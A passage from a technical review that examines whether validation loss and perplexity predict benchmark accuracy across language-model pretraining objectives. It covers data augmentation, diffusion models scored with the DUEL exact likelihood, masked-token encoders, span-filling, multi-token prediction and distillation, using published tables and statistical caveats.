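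*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares ways of varying repeated text. The researchers replaced some input tokens at random, reversed half the sequences, or sometimes trained the model to predict a token up to five positions ahead. Their models had 150 million parameters and trained on only 75 million tokens. Without any variation, validation loss was lowest after 16 passes through the data.

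The table shows the eight models tested zero-shot, each at its lowest-loss checkpoint. The last column leaves out COPA, a small set of two-option questions about cause and effect.

| Variation | Validation loss | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average without COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% replacement, reversal and predicting ahead | 3.792 | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| Reversal and predicting ahead | 3.824 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
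| 15% replacement | 3.826 | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| Predicting ahead | 3.870 | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| 15% replacement and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| 15% replacement and predicting ahead | 3.909 | 41.2% | 38.4% |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% | 38.7% |

The model with the lowest loss had the second-highest accuracy, and the rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy was about 0.59. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower loss improves accuracy overall, since all seven variations beat the unvaried model, but that the scores are too noisy to rank the models precisely.

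Even the overall improvement is uncertain. Random guessing would average 40% on these five benchmarks, so every model was close to chance. COPA has only 100 questions, and a difference of two correct answers accounts for nearly all of the gap between first and second place. Without COPA, the averages span only 1.2 points, and one variation does worse than no variation. The study therefore gives little evidence for or against loss as a proxy.

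### Choosing a recipe and choosing when to stop

The evidence supports using validation loss to compare well-regularised runs at their best checkpoints, because overconfidence has had less time to distort the loss by then and the results from Kim's study and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* apply most directly. Each run should finish its own learning-rate schedule, because Chai and Xiong found that comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run can rank models in the wrong order. In the augmentation study, the final reduction in learning rate mostly preserved the order, but it lowered one model's loss by 0.086 and moved it ahead of another.

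Validation loss is a poor basis for deciding when to stop a run that has begun to overfit, because accuracy may peak long after the loss reaches its minimum, or at about the same time. A team that cares about accuracy should save checkpoints past that minimum and test them on benchmarks with enough questions to detect a small change.

This also leaves some doubt about comparisons between recipes. A recipe with a higher minimum loss could still be the better choice if its accuracy keeps improving for longer after that minimum. Kim and colleagues also chose the number of passes by loss, so their results do not rule this out.

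To estimate how much of a rise in loss comes from general overconfidence, a team can divide the model's raw scores for all tokens by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate held-out text. This makes every prediction less extreme without changing which token scores highest. If most of the rise disappears, overconfidence is the main cause. If the rise remains, the model may have become worse at ranking tokens, or it may be overconfident only about certain kinds of text, which a single constant cannot correct.

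## Next-token models and diffusion models compared

Comparing a next-token model with a diffusion language model by loss is harder than comparing two models trained on the same objective. Developers can calculate a next-token model's loss exactly, but for a diffusion model they usually report only a likelihood bound, which can be well above the true loss. A comparison can mislead because the bound overstates the true loss or because the true loss does not track accuracy. The scaling studies below use fresh text. Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models can overtake next-token models when the training text repeats many times.

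### How masked diffusion training works

Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, train such a model by repeating these steps:

1. Take a training text and draw a masking level $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability $t$, independently of the other tokens.
3. Run the network once on the damaged text. It uses the surviving tokens on both sides of each gap and gives a probability to every possible token at every masked position.
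4. Add up the negative log-probabilities of the original tokens at the masked positions, and divide the sum by $t$.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the result.

Heavier masking leaves more tokens to predict, and dividing by $t$ compensates for this, so every masking level counts equally. The average over all levels and masks is the likelihood bound:

$$-\ln p(x) \;\le\; \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \text{ masked}} -\ln p(x_i \mid \text{unmasked tokens})\Big]\, dt$$

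A masked diffusion model generates text by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several passes. It can fill several positions in one pass, whereas a next-token model needs a pass for every token.

Some developers leave out the division by $t$ during training. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the weight $1/t$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero, which makes the updates noisy. They trained without the weight but kept it when measuring validation loss. This reduced the compute their masked model needed to match a next-token model's loss from about 16 times the next-token model's compute to about 14 times.

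The training loss of such a model is not a likelihood bound. Suppose a model's average loss on a masked token rises linearly from 2 nats under the lightest masking to 4 nats under the heaviest. Its bound is 3.00 nats per token, but its unweighted training loss is only 1.67. A second model, whose average loss on a masked token rises from 2.5 to 3.7 nats, has a lower training loss (1.65) but a higher, and therefore worse, bound (3.10).

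### Why the bound averages over random orders

A text with randomly masked tokens looks like a text that a model has partly written by filling in tokens in random order. Training on random masks therefore amounts to training on every order in which a model could write the text. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound equals the loss from filling in the tokens one at a time, averaged over all orders.

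For a perfect model, the prediction order would make no difference, because the chain rule of probability gives the same total for every order. Trained models are imperfect, and some orders are harder than others. For example, guessing the ninth word of a sentence from only the second and fifteenth words is harder than guessing it from the first eight.

A model might give a two-token text a probability of 1/4 when it fills in the left token first, and 1/16 when it fills in the right token first.

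| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Average of the two losses, 2 and 4 bits | 3.00 |
| Exact loss if the model picks an order at random | Negative logarithm of the average probability, 5/32 | 2.68 |
| Exact loss if the model always starts on the left | Negative logarithm of 1/4 | 2.00 |

The bound is 0.32 bits too high even for a model that writes in random order, because the average of the losses is never below the loss of the average probability. The other 0.68 bits arise because the bound includes an order that the model in this example never uses. Writing in random order lowers the quality of the text, so large diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream usually fill in the positions where they are most confident first.

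### DUEL, an exact likelihood

DUEL (Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood) applies to any masked diffusion model that uses a fixed rule to choose which positions to unmask next, such as taking the position with the most confident prediction. To evaluate a given text, the program replays the generation process, starting with every token masked. At each step it runs the network, uses the rule to pick a position, records the model's probability for the true token there, and reveals that token. It repeats this until no token is masked. The sum of the negative log-probabilities is the exact loss.

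In general, the probability of a text is a sum over every order in which the model could have written it, and a text of $L$ tokens has at least $L!$ orders. A fixed rule for choosing the order gives every order but one a probability of zero, so only one term of the sum remains. In the two-token example, DUEL would return 2.00 bits for the model that always starts on the left.

The method does not work if the sampler picks positions at random or changes tokens it has already filled in. It also takes a lot of compute for long texts, because it needs a separate pass for each step.

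Turok and colleagues rescored the next-token and masked models that Nie and colleagues had trained for the comparison that produced the widely cited 16-fold compute gap. At $10^{20}$ operations, the best masked model's loss was 2.897 nats under the bound but 2.825 under DUEL with tokens revealed from left to right. This reduced the compute gap from 15.9-fold to 9.4-fold. The small change in loss had a large effect on the gap because a next-token model's loss falls by only about 13% for each tenfold increase in compute.

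How likelihood is calculated also affects multiple-choice accuracy. Turok and colleagues scored the same model, LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, in three ways on six tasks with fairly long answer options. Its average accuracy was 54.3% with the bound, 56.8% with DUEL in order of confidence, and 58.5% with DUEL from left to right. On a reading-comprehension test for law-school applicants, the difference between the bound and left-to-right scoring was 9.7 points. Accuracy comparisons between diffusion and next-token models can therefore depend heavily on how the evaluation program scores the diffusion model.

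### Ten designs at equal compute

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, by Wang, He and colleagues, is the largest test of whether exact loss and accuracy agree across these objectives. The researchers trained 1,741 models of ten designs on one dataset with one tokenizer. The designs were a next-token model, a masked model that treats the whole text at once, and eight block-diffusion models. At each of five compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, the researchers looked for the best model size.

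A block-diffusion model divides the text into short blocks and generates them from left to right, using masked diffusion within each block. Four of the eight models used a single network. The other four used an encoder–decoder design, in which one part of the network processes the finished blocks and another fills in the current one. The encoder–decoder design takes less compute per training step.

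Wang and colleagues calculated each design's compute multiple, which is the training compute it needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a next-token model needs to reach the same loss. The table shows this multiple at the largest budget, and zero-shot accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Design | Compute multiple, by bound | Compute multiple, by DUEL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
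| Next-token | 1 | 1 | 44.5% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 42.3% |
| One network, blocks of 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 41.8% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 8 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 42.6% |
| One network, blocks of 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 41.8% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 16 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 41.3% |
| One network, blocks of 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 41.6% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 32 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 41.5% |
| One network, blocks of 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 41.3% |
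| Masked, whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 | 40.9% |

Rescoring the same whole-text models with DUEL cut their multiple from 17.8 to 12.8. Better designs account for the rest of the improvement, reaching 7.8 with an encoder–decoder and blocks of 32, and 3.0 with blocks of 4. Smaller blocks bring a model closer to next-token prediction but reduce how many tokens it can generate at once.

Wang's figure of 12.8 is higher than Turok's 9.4 partly because the two teams measured the gap between their curves differently. Wang and colleagues measured how much less compute a next-token model needs to match the diffusion model's loss. Turok and colleagues extended the diffusion model's curve until it reached the next-token model's loss. Wang's figure would be 10.5 with Turok's method. The teams also revealed tokens in different orders, with Wang and colleagues revealing them in order of confidence.

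The exact loss from DUEL can be higher than the bound, because the bound applies only to the loss under random order. For a whole-text model with 336 million parameters at the smallest budget, the exact loss was 3.622 and the bound was 3.616. Exact scoring of the whole-text models also took about 3.5 times as many GPU hours as training them.

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy for five of the ten designs: next-token, encoder–decoder with blocks of 4 and of 32, one network with blocks of 32, and whole-text masking. Among these five, the order by accuracy matched the order by loss exactly at the three largest budgets. The match is looser across all ten designs, where the rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy works out at 0.48, 0.74, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.90 from the smallest budget to the largest. The next-token model had the lowest loss and the highest accuracy at every budget.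 At the smallest budget, the whole-text masked model had the highest loss but tied for second in accuracy.

Much of the disagreement may be noise. The average over eight benchmarks has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points from the choice of questions alone, and the nine diffusion designs differ by at most 1.7 points at the largest budget. Wang and colleagues also used the same learning rate and batch size for every design and only one random seed, so they could not measure how much accuracy varies between otherwise identical runs. The high correlation at $10^{20}$ operations is good evidence that loss separates the best designs from the worst, but weak evidence that it correctly ranks designs next to each other in the table.

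Wang and colleagues started with eleven benchmarks and kept eight. They dropped WinoGrande because accuracy stayed at chance, COPA because its scores were too noisy, and BoolQ because accuracy fell as compute rose. They based these decisions on results averaged over all ten designs, so the selection does not directly favour agreement between loss and accuracy across designs. But on BoolQ lower loss went with lower accuracy, so dropping it removes a counterexample, even if the most likely explanation is that the models were too weak for the task.

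### Equal loss without equal accuracy

Wang's results also allow a stricter test. Du and colleagues found that next-token models with equal loss had about equal accuracy, whatever their size. If exact loss had the same relationship to accuracy in diffusion models, a masked diffusion model and a next-token model with equal loss should also have about equal accuracy.

The table compares the best next-token model at the smallest budget with the best whole-text masked model at ten times that budget.

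| | Next-token model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | $6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Exact loss (nats per token) | 2.84 | 2.87 |
| Average accuracy | 36.5% | 39.5% |
| HellaSwag | 28.9% | 31.9% |
| SciQ | 60.1% | 66.0% |
| PIQA | 61.1% | 59.6% |
| LAMBADA | 16.6% | 26.9% |

The masked model has a slightly higher loss but is 3 points more accurate on average, and it does better on six of the eight benchmarks. LAMBADA contributes the most to this gap, but the gap is still 2 points without it. The result is similar at the next pair of budgets, where a next-token model with a loss of 2.74 averages 37.6% and a masked model with a loss of 2.78 averages 40.9%.

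The two objectives therefore seem to have separate curves from loss to accuracy, just as different training datasets do. At equal compute, the gap in accuracy is smaller than the gap in loss would suggest. With $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the next-token model's loss was 0.41 nats lower than the masked model's, but its accuracy was only 2.3 points higher. Among the next-token models alone, a slightly smaller drop in loss, from 2.84 to 2.46, raised accuracy by 5.3 points.

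In Wang's comparison, the next-token model's loss was so much lower that this offset did not change the ranking. But if a future diffusion model came within 0.05 nats of a next-token model, the one with the higher loss might well be more accurate. A team also cannot estimate a diffusion model's accuracy from a loss-to-accuracy curve fitted to next-token models.

An older result is consistent with this. Nie and colleagues compared a 1.1-billion-parameter masked model with TinyLlama, a next-token model of the same size, using the same data and about the same compute. The masked model did better on four of eight zero-shot benchmarks, despite its much higher loss. They also improved their masked model's accuracy on all eight benchmarks without retraining it, by favouring answers that become more probable when the model is given the question. The gain was 7 points on OpenBookQA and 5 on LAMBADA.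 Scoring changes like this one can hide or exaggerate the effect of a difference in loss.

### Masked, uniform-state and interpolating diffusion

Uniform-state diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary during training, instead of masking them. The model has to identify which tokens are wrong and predict the correct ones, which is harder than filling in masked tokens. However, it can change a token several times while generating text, so it can correct its own mistakes.

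Sahoo and colleagues compared three diffusion models with a next-token model. MDLM is a masked model, Duo is a uniform-state model, and Eso-LM is an interpolating model, which can mix diffusion with next-token prediction. The researchers trained Eso-LM only on diffusion. It uses the same masking as MDLM, but each token can draw on fewer of the others, so the model can store earlier calculations and generate text faster.

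They first trained small models at the five budgets that Wang and colleagues later used. MDLM, Duo and Eso-LM needed about 14, 23 and 32 times as much compute as the next-token model to match its loss. They then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens. The zero-shot column averages ARC-Easy, BoolQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA, RACE and SIQA.

| Model | Compute multiple in the small runs | Zero-shot average | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
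|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 1 | 56.9% | 62.9% |
| MDLM (masked) | 14 | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| Duo (uniform-state) | 23 | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Eso-LM (interpolating) | 32 | 41.1% | 33.4% |

Ranking the models by zero-shot accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by loss, except that MDLM and Duo swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Those two differ by 0.2 points, and each average has a standard error of about half a point, so they are effectively tied. On GSM8K, Duo moves from third place to first and the rank correlation falls to 0.4.

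With only four models, neither correlation means much. If loss and accuracy were unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.8 or more would still occur one time in six, and one of 0.4 or more three times in eight. The differences in accuracy are more informative. The next-token model's 10-point zero-shot lead and Eso-LM's 6-point deficit against MDLM and Duo are both far too large to be noise from the choice of questions.

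The averages above use the paper's results table, which conflicts with its text on ARC-Easy. The text describes MDLM as the best diffusion model on that benchmark, but the table gives Duo 53.4% and MDLM 50.5%. If the table has these two scores swapped, the correct averages would be 47.4% for MDLM and 46.6% for Duo, and the zero-shot order would match the order of losses exactly.

BoolQ also makes this comparison less reliable, because always answering "yes" scores about 62% on it. MDLM scored 62.8% and Duo 59.6%, so neither showed much ability on the task. Without BoolQ, Duo's lead over MDLM grows from 0.2 to 0.9 points.

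von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, offer a second comparison of masked and uniform-state diffusion. They trained one model of each kind with 3 billion parameters and $10^{21}$ operations. The masked model had the lower bound and also the higher average on six multiple-choice benchmarks, 47.9% against 46.6%. More than half of that lead comes from BoolQ, where the masked model scored 60.9% and the uniform-state model 56.4%. Without BoolQ it is 0.6 points.

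They also observed that the uniform-state model did relatively well on reasoning and the masked model on knowledge. Sahoo's results only partly match this pattern. Duo led on ARC-Easy and trailed on BoolQ, consistent with the pattern, but it also led slightly on PIQA and OpenBookQA, which von Rütte and colleagues count as knowledge tasks. Their GSM8K scores without fine-tuning, 2.05% for the uniform-state model and 1.67% for the masked one, differ by only five problems.

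The difference in loss between masked and uniform-state diffusion seems to shrink as models grow. Von Rütte and colleagues measured a gap of 3.2% at $10^{18}$ operations and 1.7% at $10^{21}$. Sahoo's compute multiples come from runs of at most $10^{20}$ operations, and the models with 1.7 billion parameters took roughly 200 times as much compute. MDLM and Duo may have been much closer in loss at that size than the multiples of 14 and 23 suggest, in which case loss would predict a tie in accuracy.

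### The GSM8K reversal

Duo's lead on GSM8K is the strongest evidence in Sahoo's study against choosing models by loss, but it was measured after further training. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five passes over 385,000 worked problems and reported the result from the best of several learning rates. All four models then generated their answers from left to right, one token at a time.

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions. Duo's 7-point lead over MDLM is unlikely to be due to that choice, but its 2.9-point lead over the next-token model could be. Each model was pretrained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

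Fine-tuning also reversed the order in the weight-decay experiments. Pretraining loss does not measure how quickly a model learns a new task from examples. A uniform-state model's practice at finding and correcting wrong tokens might help it learn new tasks, but Sahoo and colleagues did not test this explanation. A team that plans to fine-tune its model should fine-tune the candidates before choosing between them. This result should carry little weight if the team is interested in zero-shot accuracy.

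### Why the two studies draw different conclusions

Wang and colleagues conclude that improvements in likelihood carry over to accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can be misleading across families. Their zero-shot results conflict less than their conclusions do, since the next-token model ranked first in both studies and the only two models that swapped ranks in Sahoo's study were nearly tied.

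All nine of Wang's diffusion designs use masking, so their losses are measured on the same kind of task. In Sahoo's study, MDLM and Eso-LM share a masking process and a formula for the bound, and the model with the lower loss was clearly better both zero-shot and on GSM8K. The ranking by loss differed from the ranking by benchmark results only in comparisons with Duo, which is trained to undo a different kind of corruption, and with the next-token model after fine-tuning.

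Bounds for different kinds of damage can be loose by different amounts. If a masked model had a bound of 3.00 and a true loss of 2.90, and a uniform-state model had a bound of 3.10 and a true loss of 2.80, the bounds would rank them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues removed this problem by using DUEL to compute exact likelihoods, but DUEL cannot do this for Duo, which may change a token more than once and so can reach the same text in many ways. These results therefore don't show whether Duo's true loss is higher than MDLM's.

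Exact loss is a reasonable guide for choosing among masked designs when the differences are large. A team choosing between masking and random replacement has to compare accuracies directly. So does a team choosing between a diffusion model and a next-token model that are closely matched, because equal loss did not bring equal accuracy even with exact scoring.

### Speed of generation

Many developers want diffusion models because they can generate text quickly, but loss does not measure speed. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the quality of each model's text at a given speed. They took the best model of each kind at each of the five smaller budgets and generated 1,000 samples with different numbers of passes. They measured quality by generative perplexity, the perplexity of the samples under another model, in this case Llama-2 7B.

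The next-token models produced the best text but were the slowest, so they were the best choice only below 200 tokens per second. Duo was best between 200 and 400 and above 600, and Eso-LM was best between 400 and 600. MDLM was never the best choice, although it had the lowest loss of the three diffusion models. A team that needs 300 tokens per second and chooses a diffusion model by loss would pick MDLM, although Duo is better at that speed by this measure.

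However, a model can score well on generative perplexity by repeating itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) recommends also reporting the entropy of the samples, a measure of their variety, because the two measures together indicate how far the samples are from a reference distribution. Sahoo and colleagues reported entropy, and Duo's samples were slightly less varied than the others, which may explain some of its advantage.

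Turok and colleagues compared DUEL and generative perplexity with the verdicts of a language model that judged pairs of unlabeled samples. Each pair came from one model using two different rules for choosing positions. In the 14 comparisons with a clear winner, generative perplexity matched the judge 8 times and DUEL matched it every time. For the smaller of their two models, generative perplexity gave the best score to the most repetitive text, which the judge ranked last. Exact likelihood can therefore help choose a masked model's rule for choosing positions, though it does not measure the model's speed.

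Duo's advantages in GSM8K accuracy and speed also come from different settings. The accuracy was scored with Duo writing one token at a time, at 24.6 tokens per second, about the same speed as the other three models. Duo gains its speed advantage by writing many tokens in few passes, so a team that wants both would have to measure its accuracy at that setting.

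## Masked-token, span-filling, multi-token and distillation objectives

A diffusion model's bound applies to the probability of a whole text. Several other objectives have losses that measure something else, because these objectives change which tokens the model predicts, how much of the text it can use, or what counts as the right prediction. Most evidence on them comes from models that researchers fine-tuned before testing, so it bears only indirectly on zero-shot accuracy.

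### What each loss measures

A masked-token model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. If $M$ is the set of masked positions, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{unmasked tokens})$$

usually divided by the number of masked tokens. Unlike in masked diffusion, the masking rate is normally fixed, and the loss depends heavily on it. Take a text of two tokens that always match, either "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability. A perfect next-token model has a loss of one bit on the first token and zero on the second, or 0.5 bits per token. A perfect masked-token model has a loss of zero when only one token is masked and one bit per token when both are. Its average loss per masked token is therefore 0.2 bits at a masking rate of 20% and 0.5 bits at 50%, although no model could do better at either rate.

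The diffusion bound averages over all masking rates, which gives the correct figure of 0.5 bits per token. A team can calculate the same bound for a model trained at a single rate, but the bound may be very loose because the model saw little heavily masked text in training.

Span-filling, also called span corruption, replaces short passages with placeholders, and the model predicts them token by token. Each prediction can use the text on both sides of the gap and the part of the passage already written. The loss gives an exact likelihood for the missing passages given the rest of the text, but not for the whole text. The loss also changes with the number and length of the gaps.

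Multi-token prediction keeps the next-token loss and adds losses for tokens further ahead. With $n$ tokens predicted at each position, the total is

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If one model has losses of 2.5, 4.0, 4.8 and 5.2 nats on the next four tokens, and another has 2.6, 3.9, 4.7 and 5.1, the second has the lower total (16.3 against 16.5) but is worse at predicting the next token. The $i = 1$ term is an ordinary next-token loss, so it is easy to compare the models on a common likelihood.

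Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Developers often mix this with ordinary training:

$$L = \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{next-token}}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two match exactly, however good or bad the teacher is. If the student is a next-token model, a team can instead measure its exact likelihood on held-out text. Any remaining mismatch with accuracy then can't come from the formula for the loss, as it could with masked-token training.

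### Masked and next-token training for encoders

Developers use masked-token training mainly for encoders, models that turn text into internal representations for tasks such as classification and search. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared it with next-token training, using 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model trained on the same text, about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and the masked-token models trained with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of tokens masked.

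They then fine-tuned the models on each task dataset with six learning rates and five random seeds. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models, with a masking rate of 40%. Each row averages three datasets, and the measure differs between task types.

| Task type | Masked-token | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying whole texts | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names and other entities | 92.5 | 92.5 |
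| Finding answers in a passage | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieving relevant documents | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Masked-token training scored clearly higher than next-token training on classification and question answering at all three sizes. On labelling, the two were about equal, with the next-token model slightly ahead at 610 million parameters. The question-answering gap shrinks from 26 points to 13 without one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the masked-token model scored 56.0 and the next-token model 4.9. Fine-tuning let every model use text on both sides of each token. The next-token models had never done this before, which may explain part of their deficit.

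Training loss is a poor guide for choosing a masking rate. Hiding less text makes prediction easier, so a rate of 20% should give the lowest training loss. But at 1 billion parameters, 20% was not the best rate for any of the four task types. The 50% model was best on retrieval, scoring 2.7 points above the 20% model. At 610 million parameters, 20% was best on everything except retrieval. Each rate was tested with only one pretraining run per model size, and question-answering scores dipped oddly at 30% in both larger sizes, so small differences between rates may be due to chance.

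The ranking also changed during training, with next-token models ahead early on and masked-token models ahead on most tasks later. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore tried using one objective after the other. A 610-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps on next tokens and then 32,000 steps on masked tokens scored 67.8 on question answering, against 62.8 for 42,000 steps of masked-token training alone. It was also slightly better on the other three task types. The losses of these two models are comparable because both finish with the same masked-token task, but neither is comparable with the loss of a model trained only on next tokens.

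### Zero-shot accuracy by architecture and objective

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) tested zero-shot accuracy directly, using large models trained on 168 billion tokens of C4. Some of the models used a prefix objective, in which the model reads the beginning of a text in both directions and the loss covers only the rest. The table gives average accuracy on about 30 datasets.

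| Architecture | Objective | Average share of tokens in the loss | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, reading left to right | Next-token | 100% | 44.2% |
| Decoder, reading the prefix both ways | Prefix | 50% | 43.5% |
| Encoder–decoder | Prefix | 50% | 39.9% |
| Random guessing | – | – | 32.9% |

The next-token model did best, but it also learned from about twice as many predictions for a similar amount of compute. Much of its advantage on some of the tasks came from LAMBADA, which closely resembles next-token prediction. A second test used differently worded prompts on 11 datasets, 10 of which were among the 30 or so in the first test. On the second test, all three models scored within a point of random guessing.

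The study left span-filling models out of this comparison because they are poorly suited to answering prompts without further training. The order reversed after fine-tuning on many prompted tasks, and an encoder–decoder pretrained on span-filling did best.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues also measured how much training it takes to convert a model to another objective. They took a decoder pretrained on span-filling and continued training it on next-token prediction. It needed 105 billion more tokens to reach the loss that a next-token model had reached after 168 billion tokens from scratch. Conversion therefore lets researchers compare a span-filling model with next-token models by loss, but it takes a lot of extra training, and the resulting loss is that of the converted model, not the original.

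### Multi-token prediction helps some tasks and not others

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) added a separate output layer for each future token. To keep the parameter count the same, they removed as many layers from the shared part of the network as they added. After training, the model can generate text with the next-token output alone, or use the others to generate faster.

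The results depended on the task and the size of the model. On programming problems, multi-token prediction made small models worse and large ones better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of code solved 30.0% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test, when trained to predict only the next token, and 33.8% when trained to predict the next four. Among models that read single bytes, training to predict the next eight bytes raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%.

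Multi-token prediction did not improve multiple-choice accuracy in 7-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text. Predicting two tokens at once made no difference to the average on six standard benchmarks, and predicting four lowered it slightly. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the two-token model was ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion.

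Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra losses give more weight to choice points, tokens that determine how the text continues. If the model gets such a token wrong, it will probably get several later ones wrong too. In their simplified example, where the model predicts $n$ tokens at once, a choice point has a weight of $n(n+1)/2$ and any other token a weight of $n$. With four tokens, the weights are 10 and 4. Ordinary next-token loss weights them equally. If this explanation is right, a model could become better at writing programs without a matching fall in next-token loss. A team that tries the method should therefore test the model's generated answers as well as measure its loss.

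Newer methods move further from individual tokens. *LightMTP* (2026), a multi-token prediction method, cites work on predicting the next concept in a learned code and on training with summaries of future text. Losses on concepts or summaries don't convert naturally to the probability of a text, so a team would again need a separate next-token loss to compare such models.

### A perplexity that usually picks the worse model

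Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether a common next-token loss solves the problem. They trained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Thirty-five variants paired each of seven objectives (next-token, prefix and span-filling training, and four mixtures of these) with each of five learning rates. The other 15 changed the training text.

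The researchers fine-tuned all 50 model variants on 11 datasets and averaged the scores within each of three task types. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of models, they checked whether a proxy measured before fine-tuning predicted which model would score higher afterwards. Pairwise decision accuracy is the share of these predictions that were correct, with 50% expected from random guessing.

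| Proxy before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Span-filling perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, retrieved document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

The few-shot prompts had one worked example for commonsense questions and five for the others. Only the score with a retrieved document was a good proxy throughout.

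A proxy unrelated to the outcome would be right about half the time, so 33% means that next-token perplexity systematically favored the worse model. On commonsense questions, picking the model with the higher perplexity would have been right about two times in three. Perplexity's accuracy fell further as the difference between the two fine-tuned models grew, which is when the choice matters most, whereas noise would have had its largest effect on the closest pairs.

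The individual scores in the paper show two causes, one of which is the learning rate. For all seven objectives, the highest learning rate gave worse next-token perplexity than the lowest but better scores after fine-tuning on all three task types. Among pairs of models that differed only in learning rate, the one with lower perplexity did better on commonsense tasks in only 11 of 67 cases, excluding ties. Weight decay had a similar effect in the experiments described earlier, where the setting with the lowest loss was not the best after fine-tuning.

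The other cause is the training objective. Span-filling leaves less training for next-token prediction, which raises next-token perplexity, but it seems to prepare a model well for fine-tuning. Among pairs of models with the same learning rate and different objectives, the model with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in 27 of 100 cases.

Before fine-tuning, by contrast, the model with the lower perplexity had the higher one-example commonsense score in 65 of the same 99 pairs. Most of these scores are within a point or two of each other, so 66% is only a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that next-token perplexity has some value for choosing an objective when the model will not be fine-tuned, and that the failure in the table occurs mainly after fine-tuning.

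Span-filling perplexity may predict fine-tuned scores partly because of which models were compared. Every variant trained with span-filling had a better span-filling perplexity than every variant trained without it, and the variants trained with it tended to do better after fine-tuning. Among the five next-token models that differed only in learning rate, span-filling perplexity did not follow the fine-tuned scores.

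The data has some flaws. Two pairs of variants have identical results throughout, and one model scores 0.15% on questions answered from memory, while all the others score between 34% and 40%. That model appears in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so correcting its score could not raise the share of pairs that next-token perplexity ranks correctly to 50%.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on all five proxies, which was right on 73% to 75% of the model pairs it had not been trained on. It was right about 90% of the time when the fine-tuned models differed most, but little better than guessing when they were close. It is therefore more useful for discarding weak candidates than for choosing between good ones.

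### Distilled models that read bytes

Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* that bits per byte isn't a fair measure across training objectives or tokenizers, even though it should be fairer for distilled models, which still give an exact probability to the next token or byte. They trained students that read ordinary tokens, single bytes, or bytes with an extra marker at the end of each token. Each kind had an ordinary version and one distilled from Llama 3 8B. Each student's layers had 1.28 billion parameters in total.

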